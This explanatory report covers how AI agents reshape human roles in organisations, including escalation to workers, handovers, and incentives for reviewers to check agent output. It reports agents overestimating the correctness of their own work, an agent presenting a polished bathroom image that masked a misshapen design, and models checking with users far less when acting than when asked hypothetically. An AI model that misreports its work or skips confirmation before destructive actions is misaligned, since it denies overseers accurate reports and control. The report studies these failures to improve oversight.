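# How AI agents change the work of the people around them, and whether the organisation performs better

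## What an AI agent changes for the people around it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write software, analyse data and prepare reports. When an agent takes over part of the work, the people around it start handling the cases it failed on, checking what it produced and telling it what to do next. The organisation's performance then depends on how well people do these new tasks, as well as on how good the agent is. Engineers and psychologists encountered a similar problem decades ago in power stations and cockpits, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

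### Agents and assistants

A support worker with an AI assistant reads a customer's complaint, sees a suggested reply on the screen, and sends it, edits it or ignores it. An agent that receives the same complaint looks up the order, decides whether the customer qualifies for a refund, pays any refund due, writes to the customer and closes the case. The same underlying model can do either job, depending on how the organisation arranges the work. When it works as an agent, its replies and refunds reach the customer without a worker having to act, unless somebody stops them.

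An AI agent changes which cases workers see. Workers who use an AI assistant still read every case, so they know, without trying, what customers are complaining about that week. When an agent handles the cases instead, workers see only the ones it passes on. These are not a representative sample, because most are cases that the agent could not finish and flagged as unfinished.

The line between an assistant and an agent is not sharp. An agent that must wait for approval before each payment falls between the two. A worker who sends every draft without reading it has turned an assistant into an agent, though no manager decided on it. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), calls this habit "passive pasting" and suggests that it may account for some of the gains that inexperienced workers show in experiments.

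### Three jobs that remain

When an agent fails, someone has to take over, and that worker is the fallback. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, call a remote specialist for guidance when they meet an ambiguous stretch of road. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), which gives this example, uses an economic model to examine how much a firm should keep its workers involved in work that an AI system usually does better. The model separates the system's capability from its reliability. Capability is how good the system's output is when it works, and it determines how much the organisation loses when a person has to stand in. Reliability is the probability that the system works at all, so it determines how often the fallback is needed. An agent that is strong on both rarely needs help, so the worker who is called may not have done the task for months, and there is some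 evidence that unused skill fades.

Reviewing means approving, correcting or rejecting what the agent has produced. Singh and colleagues report that about three-quarters of new code at Google now comes from AI, up from about half in late 2025. This code goes to engineers for approval, and they are responsible for it even though they did not write it.

Directing agents is the newest of the jobs. The worker writes the brief, divides the work among the agents, decides what each may do without asking, and chooses between conflicting results. Agents are already taking over part of this job. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model released in November 2026, describes engineering work that runs for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of others and sometimes more than a thousand. The person directing the lead agent is responsible for work that no one could follow in detail.

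One worker may do all three jobs in a single morning, so time spent on a careful review is not available for an urgent failed case.

### How much agents can now do

How much people take over and review depends on how capable the agents are, and this has changed fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, most of them from workers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent works alone from the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the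 share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the index, or one project in forty. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the index. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for the next best models in its table. Better models explain only part of the rise, because for the July results the testers also gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

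At a score of 41.3%, a client would still turn down nearly six projects in ten, and somebody has to find out which ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall on projects that had taken a professional longer, so a manager cannot simply give the agent the short jobs and keep the long ones. The appearance of the work is also becoming a less reliable guide to its quality. Many failures in the 2025 tests were crude, with 17.6% of deliverables containing corrupted files and 35.7% incomplete. In the July tests, one AI model used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but a reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover that the design it supposedly showed was untextured and misshapen. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick similarly writes that Claude Fable 5.2's remaining gaps no longer consist of simple errors,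 which makes them harder to describe.

The testers couldn't rely on an automated judge to do the checking either. They built one and calibrated it on older models, where it agreed with people on the overall pass rate. On a newer model, it passed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. The human evaluators in the original study needed an average of only 11.4 minutes per project, compared with 11.5 hours of work, but they could check the agent's version against a professional's finished one, which a reviewer in an ordinary firm doesn't have.

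The index also leaves out projects that require dealing with a client or working in a team, so it measures the agent alone. The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, giving leading models its own recurring tasks and judging the results by the standards it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Work that is two-thirds right can save a colleague a lot of time, or it can take longer to fix than to do from scratch.

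### Older ideas about automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where a computer ran the system and a human operator stood by. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, and few designers consider whether those tasks make a sensible job. The tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over from it.

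Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. They also lack context. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

Watching a computer work is hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A deeper problem is that the operator must judge whether the computer is deciding well, when the company installed it because it makes these decisions better than the operator does. The operator can only check whether the result looks acceptable.

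Bainbridge concluded that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people. Both conclusions apply directly to AI agents.

The points about practice and context seem to apply to office work almost unchanged. The point about vigilance is less certain, because it rests on people staring at displays, and reading a hundred replies written by an agent is a different activity that needs its own evidence. A plant operator may also have only seconds to act, while a code reviewer can usually take an hour, and Bainbridge grants that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. She also asked that automatic systems fail obviously, and the handsome bathroom picture shows how far current agents can be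 from that.

A 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley distinguishes misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people miss its failures or make biased decisions. For example, when the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

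False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when real faults are rare. Suppose 2% of an agent's 6,000 weekly cases contain an error. An alarm that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good cases will produce 108 true alarms and 294 false ones each week. Workers who find that nearly three in four alarms are false may well stop looking.

In this vocabulary, abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the workers' role becomes a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge described this situation, and Parasuraman and Riley add that it can lead workers into both misuse and disuse. Research has often found both, according to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001). A campaign to make workers trust an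 agent more could therefore reduce disuse but increase misuse, and a campaign to make them trust it less could do the reverse.

Automation bias, a narrower idea than misuse, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it deserves. A reviewer may approve a wrong refund because the agent proposed it, or overlook a problem because the agent did not flag it. Accepting output without a check is not always a mistake, because how much checking it deserves depends on how often the output is wrong, how serious an error would be and how much effort a check takes.

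### A support desk

In an invented example, a support desk receives 10,000 cases a week. A worker takes 6 minutes on each of the 6,000 simple cases and 16 minutes on each of the 4,000 hard ones, an average of 10 minutes per case. Labour costs $40 an hour, and each uncorrected error costs the organisation $60.

The desk then adds an agent that resolves 6,000 cases a week and passes 4,000 to workers. We assume for now that the agent resolves exactly the simple cases. Real agents will not match this split exactly, because a case that is quick for a person is not always easy for an agent.

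| Per week | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that workers handle | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Average minutes per case | 10 | 16 |
| Hours of labour | 1,667 | 1,067 |
| Cost of labour | $66,667 | $42,667 |

Workers handle 60% fewer cases, but their hours fall by only 36% because the cases that remain are the long ones. A manager who counted cases would expect to save $40,000 a week, but the desk saves only $24,000. A manager who watched the average time per case would see it rise from 10 minutes to 16, though nobody is working any slower. The $24,000 saving also assumes that hard cases take no longer than they did before. If workers who no longer see the simple cases need two more minutes for each hard one, the saving falls by $5,333 a week.

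Uncorrected errors can cancel the rest of the saving. Each simple case the agent resolves saves 6 minutes of labour, or $4, so one uncorrected error, which costs $60, cancels the saving on fifteen cases. If the agent leaves 400 more uncorrected errors a week than workers did on the same cases, the whole $24,000 is lost, even before the desk pays for the agent. A minute of a worker's time costs 67 cents, so a one-minute check on each case pays for itself if it catches an error in more than about one case in ninety.

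Now suppose the supplier adjusts the agent so that it resolves 6,500 cases a week, and the extra 500 are hard ones. Its resolution rate rises from 60% to 65%, so any report on the agent will show an improvement. Workers save 16 minutes on each of the 500 cases, worth $5,333. But if the agent makes unnoticed errors on 100 of those cases that workers would have got right, the errors cost $6,000, and the desk is $667 a week worse off.

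Research on AI at work has not established how common such cases are. Field experiments typically find productivity gains of 15–30%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, but over 70% of the experiments concern simple, well-defined tasks, and traditional companies often show little organisational change even when individuals become more productive. The combined organisation, meaning the workers, the agent and the rules that divide work between them, should be judged as one producer. When an agent's own figures improve, the question is whether this combined organisation performs better or worse than before.

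## What escalation quality is and how to judge it

The support desk's agent resolved exactly the simple cases, but a real agent keeps some cases it will get wrong and passes on others it could have finished. Escalation means passing a case from the agent to a worker. The agent, monitoring software or a worker who is watching can start it. Escalation quality is the extent to which the right cases reach a worker, early enough and with enough information, and the worker then handles them well.

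### The parts of escalation quality

Precision is the share of escalated cases that needed a person. Recall is the share of cases needing a person that reached one. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall but saves no work, while one that escalates only its most hopeless case has perfect precision but sends all its other failures to customers.

Even when an agent escalates the right case, the quality of the escalation depends on its timing, the information that comes with it, and the worker's effort after taking over. If the agent escalates late, a customer who has had to explain the problem repeatedly is harder to help, and the agent may already have sent a payment that somebody has to recover. A worker who receives only the customer's name has to start again. If the worker sends a stock apology and closes the case, the log shows a successful escalation even though the customer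 still has the problem.

Organisations can calculate two simpler figures from their logs. The escalation rate is the share of cases that the agent passes to a person, whether or not they needed it, and the resolution rate is the share that it closes without a person. If every case ends in one of these two ways, the rates add up to 100% and carry the same information. Neither is a good measure of escalation quality. A low escalation rate can come from a capable agent or from one that does not notice its failures. A high rate is also ambiguous. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, points out that frequent requests for help may reveal missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base or unclear policies.

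### When a case should go to a worker

Whether a case needs a person depends on what a mistake would cost and what the worker's time costs. Let q be the probability that the agent gets the case wrong, h the probability that a worker gets it wrong, L the cost of an error, and c the cost of having a worker handle the case. If the agent carries on, the expected cost is qL. If it escalates, the organisation pays c for certain and still expects to lose hL, because workers make mistakes too. Escalating is cheaper when qL is greater than c + hL, which is the same as

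(q − h)L > c.

Dividing by L turns this into a threshold: escalate when q is greater than h + c/L.

At the support desk, an error costs $60. Suppose an escalated case takes a worker 18 minutes, 16 for an ordinary hard case and two for reading what the agent has done. At $40 an hour, that is $12. If workers get 6% of these cases wrong, the threshold for escalating is 6% + 12/60, or 26%. An agent with a 20% chance of being wrong should therefore carry on, because the worker's time would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. If an error cost $600, the threshold would fall to 8%.

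*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a special case of this rule, in which the worker never makes an error. The threshold is then c/L, or 20% at the support desk. Because the desk's workers do make errors, using that threshold would send them every case between 20% and 26% at a loss. The paper also proves that the expected cost rises if the agent consistently overestimates or underestimates its own accuracy.

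An agent can sometimes ask a worker a question instead of handing over the whole case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent sends a worker a short question with fixed options, then finishes the job once it has the answer. If answering takes a minute, c is 67 cents, and the threshold for asking falls to about 7%. An agent with this option should therefore ask small questions much more readily than it hands over cases.

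The rule treats h and c as fixed, but they depend on how the escalation happens. A late takeover or a misleading summary makes the worker more likely to fail, and a poor handover adds minutes of reading.

### Two systems with the same escalation rate

Suppose the agent would fail on 3,000 of the desk's 10,000 weekly cases if it worked alone. The desk can choose between two escalation systems, each of which passes 4,000 cases to workers.

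| Per week | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures caught | 2,640 | 1,800 |
| Precision | 66% | 45% |
| Recall | 88% | 60% |
| Failures missed | 360 | 1,200 |
| Cost of missed failures | $21,600 | $72,000 |

Both systems escalate 40% of cases and have the same worker costs. Workers spend $48,000 worth of time on the 4,000 escalated cases and get 240 of them wrong, which costs another $14,400. Including missed failures, System A costs $84,000 a week and System B costs $134,400. Letting the agent handle everything would cost $180,000, and sending everything to workers would cost $156,000, so even System B is better than having no escalation system.

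An unnecessary escalation costs $15.60, counting the worker's time and the risk that the worker spoils a case the agent would have got right. Missing a failure costs $44.40 more than escalating it would have. One missed failure is therefore about as expensive as three unnecessary escalations, so a desk with these costs should tolerate a fair number of them.

A manager can estimate precision from the escalated cases, because workers see them. Recall is harder to estimate, because the missed failures are among the 6,000 cases that the agent closed, which no one checks. Somebody has to check a random sample of those closed cases. In a sample of 200, they should find about 12 errors under System A and about 40 under System B.

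### Whether agents recognise their own limits

The rule needs a value for q, which the agent can estimate, but agents tend to overestimate their work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 tasks and had a second copy of the same model inspect each finished solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%. An estimate of 77% implies an error probability of 23%, which is under the support desk's threshold, so the agent would carry on even though 78% of its solutions fail. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found overconfidence on long specialised tasks, though giving the agents better information reduced it.

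Overconfidence would do little harm if it were the same everywhere, because an organisation could compare past estimates with past results and correct for the difference. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this approach, finding that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking cases but need recalibrating before they can be used as probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues found less evidence that the scores rank well. Given one solution that worked and one that failed, the inspecting copy scored the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, when chance would give 50%. Confidence also fell during most attempts, but by about as much in those that succeeded as in those that failed, so a drop was little help in identifying failures.

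The inspecting copy gave more realistic estimates when it was told to look for bugs rather than to judge whether the solution was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this simply lowered all the scores. The other two models also seemed to get somewhat better at telling good work from bad, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

A good estimate does not guarantee a good decision either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions from real records, such as whether a loan application would succeed, along with an indication of how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini mostly acted on its own prediction unless the likely accuracy fell to about 53%. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated half its cases even when the likely accuracy was 91%. An organisation that replaces one model with another may therefore change its escalation policy without anyone deciding to. Telling GPT-5-mini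 that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and letting it reason more, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%.

Agents also need to notice when they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five facts removed, made vague or contradicted. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about real gaps. With all the facts supplied, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but nearly half of its questions were not about real gaps.

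This ability has improved quickly. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 24% of all the tasks when it had to ask. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 stands at 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Changes in the testing probably explain part of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 now stands at 38%. The score also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. It is good evidence that recall has improved, but little evidence about precision, because needless questions do not lower it.

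Other tests from late 2026 gave more uneven results. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. *SWE-Journey* (2026) reports that in long programming conversations, most models ask for input on fewer than a fifth of their turns. Claude Opus 5 asks on about two-thirds, which helps it work out what the user wants. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that, in ordinary use, its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

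An agent with a high overall success rate can still be poor at escalating, and an organisation that compares agents only by that rate can miss this weakness. *NFTBench* (2026), which sets agents tasks with digital ownership tokens, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks. On the 13 tasks where the right response was to ask for clarification, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 6.

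Asking an agent what it would do is also a poor test. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, showed ten models a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and let them choose whether to act or to check with the user. When given the same situations as tasks to carry out, all ten checked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most extreme case, went from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Gemini's choices also did not change on any of 12 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in how serious a mistake would be, even though L matters as much as q in the cost rule.

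Written rules worked much better. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested this way got 97% to 100% of the decisions right. The support desk can therefore tell its agent to escalate every refund above a certain amount, instead of relying on it to judge which refunds are risky. Such rules only cover situations that somebody thought of, so the desk would still need the agent's judgment, or a monitoring program, for the rest.

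### Timing, and the takeovers at Alibaba

Many problems only show up during the work, so deciding at the start which cases need a person can miss them. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it found dropped from 61% to 11%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as a decision that the agent makes repeatedly while it works, each time weighing its current chance of success against the cost of handing over. In a test with a small coding model that could pass tasks to a larger one, this did better than judging finished answers at the same cost. But a person takes longer to take over than a model, because they first have to read what has happened, and by then an irritated customer may be waiting.

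*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when people take over from an AI agent. It reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, in August 2024. For two weeks, all the workers handled every chat themselves. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent while the other 345 continued as before.

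The agent handled only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. Supervising workers handled all their other chats themselves and could watch the agent's chats on a separate screen. One monitoring program checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities. Either program could pass the chat to the worker, who could also step in unprompted. The workers did remote gig work and earned a fixed amount per chat, multiplied by a bonus for quality. They were paid per standardised chat whether they or the agent did the work, so taking over brought them no extra money.

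Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%. Ratings did not change measurably, and neither did repeat contacts, meaning customers who came back with the same problem within seven days. On the standardised chats, duration fell by about 15%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. On the other chats, which the agent never handled, duration fell by 1.8% and ratings rose by 0.09 points. These gains are a spillover, an effect of the agent on work that it does not do. Workers still had about three chats open at once, but they switched away from these other chats less often and spent six seconds less away from each. There were sixteen of these chats for every standardised one, so the small rise in their ratings was enough to offset the large fall on the standardised chats.

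To see when takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they had escalated. They matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. They measured changes in the logarithm of duration and reported them as percentages, which distorts large changes, so the table converts them exactly. For example, the fall in duration for chats without escalation is 48%, not the reported 64.6%.

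| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Program flagged frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

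When the agent met a request it could not handle, a worker could rescue the chat, though this took some extra time. Workers usually could not rescue chats that the program had escalated because of customer frustration. These escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, whereas technical escalations and unprompted takeovers came much earlier.

The workers also tried less hard in the frustrated chats. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 after other kinds of takeover. They asked fewer useful questions and offered fewer concrete solutions, though they expressed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers held back because they thought the chat was already lost. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people and animals stop trying when their efforts seem to make no difference. The pay scheme may have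 encouraged this, since workers earned no more for working harder to save a chat. But pay cannot be the whole explanation, because the same scheme applied to the technical escalations, where workers made more effort. The difference in effort was also modest, about one message in ten, and workers may have had less left to say in a chat that was nearly over.

Alibaba assigned workers at random but not escalations, which weakens the case that the delay caused the worse results. The study matched chats on what was known at the start, including the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message. Some customers who became angry with the agent would have become angry with a worker too, and the comparison group includes many who stayed calm. The table therefore probably overstates the damage from late takeovers. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and the rating figure for frustrated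 chats rests on 446 ratings across both groups. Given the standard errors, the gap in ratings between these frustrated chats and those where workers stepped in unprompted could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the nine-point gap in repeat contacts. Intervening earlier looks like good advice, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied the timing.

Chats that nobody took over account for about two-thirds of the total fall in satisfaction, when each rating change is weighted by its share of chats. Yet these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the agent communicated. Whether these chats "needed a person" depends on what the organisation counts as an error. The agent was right to keep them if only an unsolved problem counts, but its recall was poor if an unhappy customer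 counts as well.

The agent was also a 2024 system that followed scripted procedures, and about 65% of its chats ended with a worker. A current agent would probably need help less often and for different reasons, so the numbers may not apply to it. It would probably still be hard to take over from an agent that has already annoyed a customer. Whether specialised supervisors would step in sooner depends on staffing.

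### What a good handover contains

One of the Taobao chats shows what a worker needs to know when taking over from an agent. A customer had paid 653 and received a refund of only 598. The agent checked the refund, saw that it had gone through and replied that there was no issue. The worker who took over found that a service fee was missing from the refund and returned the rest. The summary "refund verified, no issue" would have accurately described what the agent did but misled the worker. It would have been more useful to give the worker the two amounts, explain that the agent had confirmed the refund but not accounted for the difference, and suggest checking the fees.

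Published proposals agree on most of what a handover should contain. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) lists the conversation so far, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent failed, and the reason for the handover. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* adds the next action, whatever is blocking it, and the policies that apply. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over unfinished work from other agents. Its example note separates recorded facts, such as which files changed and which test failed, from the previous agent's account. The note also has a line for remaining uncertainty, which the refund summary lacked.

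Keeping records separate from opinions seems worthwhile. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had people work on a task under time pressure, with interruptions, and then write a report for a successor. Combining the report with the system's records preserved more useful information than either source alone. The team tried combining them by asking a language model to summarise both, and by first matching the two sources fact by fact and marking where they disagreed. The two methods produced about the same amount of useful information, but the summary introduced considerably more false statements. The team compared only 13 handovers, and scored the reports without observing anyone resume the task.

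Hospitals offer better evidence that structure helps the person who receives a case. Staff there use standard handover formats, such as I-PASS and SBAR, which prompt the outgoing clinician to cover the same points each time. Bishop and colleagues cite studies in which medical errors and preventable harm fell after hospitals introduced these formats. Those handovers took place between people who could question each other, so the size of the benefit may differ for a note written by an agent.

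Current products concentrate on passing information along. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) says that Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce pass the conversation history to the worker, and that Intercom Fin can add a summary. None of the three is shown to test whether the worker has understood the case. A complete history is safe but slow to read. If it takes five minutes longer to read than a good note, c at the support desk rises from $12 to $15.33 and the threshold for escalating rises from 26% to about 32%. A short but misleading summary that doubles the workers' error rate from 6% to 12% also raises the threshold to 32%.

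Call centres distinguish a warm transfer, in which the first agent stays to introduce the case, from a cold transfer, in which the customer is passed on without an introduction. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) uses an economic model to compare them and finds that warm transfers are best where the firm gains most from personal service, and cold ones where it needs to serve as many customers as possible. Between these cases, the choice depends on whether an expert is free and whether another customer is waiting. An AI agent can stay with one customer while serving the next, which removes part of the reason for a cold transfer, but the worker still needs time to understand the case. A desk can check whether its handovers give workers enough information by reading a sample of escalated chats and counting how often the worker asks for something the customer has already told the AI agent.

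## Why reviewers check, or stop checking

Reviewers usually have no warning that something has gone wrong, unlike workers who take over an escalated case. Most of the work an agent sends for approval is right, so on most days a reviewer who approves everything unread gets the same results as one who reads every word. How carefully reviewers read depends partly on what they stand to gain from it.

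### Incentives, ability and responsibility

Reviewer incentives are what a reviewer personally gains or loses by checking carefully. Reviewers might earn a bonus for finding an error, gain a manager's respect, or avoid having to explain later why an absurd document went out. They mostly lose time and effort, though in some jobs they may also miss a target for the number of cases closed.

Ability is the chance that a reviewer who checks carefully will find an error. Training can raise it, but that only helps if the reviewer has a reason to check. A bonus can provide that reason, but it is wasted on a reviewer who couldn't recognise the error.

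A reviewer is formally responsible when the organisation holds them answerable for the result. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, use an older distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, the effective control that comes from initiative and information. A manager who signs whatever the agent prepares has only formal authority. Formal responsibility changes how carefully that manager reads only if the manager faces consequences when an error gets through.

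### When a careful look pays

Let p be the share of the agent's outputs that contain an error, d the chance that a careful look finds an error that is there, b what the reviewer gains from each catch, and k what a careful look costs the reviewer. Looking pays when

p × d × b > k.

Suppose a reviewer who checks carefully finds 80% of errors. Each check costs them $2 in time and effort, and each error they catch is worth $30 to them. Each missed error costs the firm $500.

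| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's expected gain from looking | Value of the look to the firm | Reward per catch that would make looking pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.40 | $40 | $25 |
| 2% | $0.48 | $8 | $125 |
| 0.5% | $0.12 | $2 | $500 |

Reviewers stop checking once the agent's error rate falls below 8.3%, but the firm wants them to keep checking until it falls below 0.5%. Between those two rates, a more accurate agent can let more errors reach customers. At a 10% error rate, reviewers check, and 2% of outputs reach customers with an error. If a new version lowers the rate to 8%, reviewers stop checking and all 8% get through. The agent's error rate has to fall to 2% before customers receive as few errors as they did when it was 10%.

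Reviewers can stop checking without being lazy or having automation bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* uses a model in which workers weigh costs and benefits correctly, and finds that tiny differences in their ability to check can lead to very different behaviour. In its example, with a 10% error rate, a reviewer who would find 70% of errors expects to gain $2.10 from checking, and so checks. A colleague who would find 65% expects to gain only $1.95, so doesn't check and catches none. A little training for the weaker reviewer could therefore have a large effect, though real people are unlikely to switch so abruptly.

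### Why better agents make checking more expensive

At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who looks at every case earns a $125 reward per catch on only 1.6% of cases, so the firm pays an average of $2 per case for a check worth $8. But the firm may not be able to tell who has caught what. It can often see only whether the final output is correct, and a correct output may mean that the reviewer fixed an error or that there was none to fix.

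Suppose the firm pays the reviewer for each correct output. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread is paid 98% of the time, and checking carefully raises that to 99.6%. The payment must be $125 for this increase of 1.6 percentage points to cover the $2 cost of checking. The firm then makes the payment on almost every case, so it spends an average of $124.50 per case for a check worth $8.

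Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a rational firm may decide against combining people and AI even when the combination would give the best results. The firm may instead delay adopting the AI system, let it work unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because that keeps people alert.

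*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the amount needed to keep reviewers checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the agent's error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles that amount. Spot-checking a random sample doesn't help, because the agent got most of those cases right and a reviewer who never looks will pass. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other doesn't help either, because two people who approve everything unread always agree.

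The proof also covers more complicated pay schemes, but for these the minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. This leaves room for cheaper schemes, such as one bonus for a faultless batch. Suppose the firm verifies 100 cases and pays only if every one is correct. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who looks at all of them has a 67% chance of the bonus, and one who looks at none has a 13% chance. A bonus of about $373 is then enough, at an average cost of roughly $2.50 per case. The firm also has to pay for the verification, and a reviewer who looks at every case still misses the bonus one time in three. The batch has to grow as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.2%, the firm has to verify about 1,000 cases to give reviewers the same chances.

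*Use It or Slowly Lose It* (Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor, 2026) adds that the firm's profit-maximising pay doesn't move steadily in one direction as AI improves. The example shows why. The table assumes that the firm pays for each correct output and can see which outputs are correct.

| Agent's error rate | Pay per case that makes reviewers look | Total cost per case with checking | Total cost per case without checking |
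|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24.50 | $34.50 | $50 |
| 8% | $30.75 | $38.75 | $40 |
| 7% | $35.21 | $42.21 | $35 |
| 2% | $124.50 | $126.50 | $10 |

As the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, the firm keeps paying for checks, and its cost per case, including the cost of errors that reach customers, rises from $34.50 to $38.75. At 7%, it gives up on checking and pays reviewers nothing extra. Further improvements in the agent reduce its costs only after that. In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast about the paper, Shumsky describes a middle zone between a predictably bad system, which people check, and a perfect one, which needs no checking. In this zone, workers feel more tempted to stop paying attention as the system improves, and the firm has to spend more to keep them engaged.

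The paradox depends on reviewers not knowing where the errors are. Wharton recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the agent still gets 2% of cases wrong, but three-quarters of its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of cases, such as refunds on orders that arrived in several parcels. The error rate in that tenth is 15%. Reviewers who gain $30 per catch can expect $3.60 from each check there, so they will check. In the remaining cases the error rate is below 0.6%, and a check is worth only $2.22 to the firm. An organisation that finds out where its agent fails may therefore get most of the benefit of checking without raising pay.

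### What happens when errors are rare

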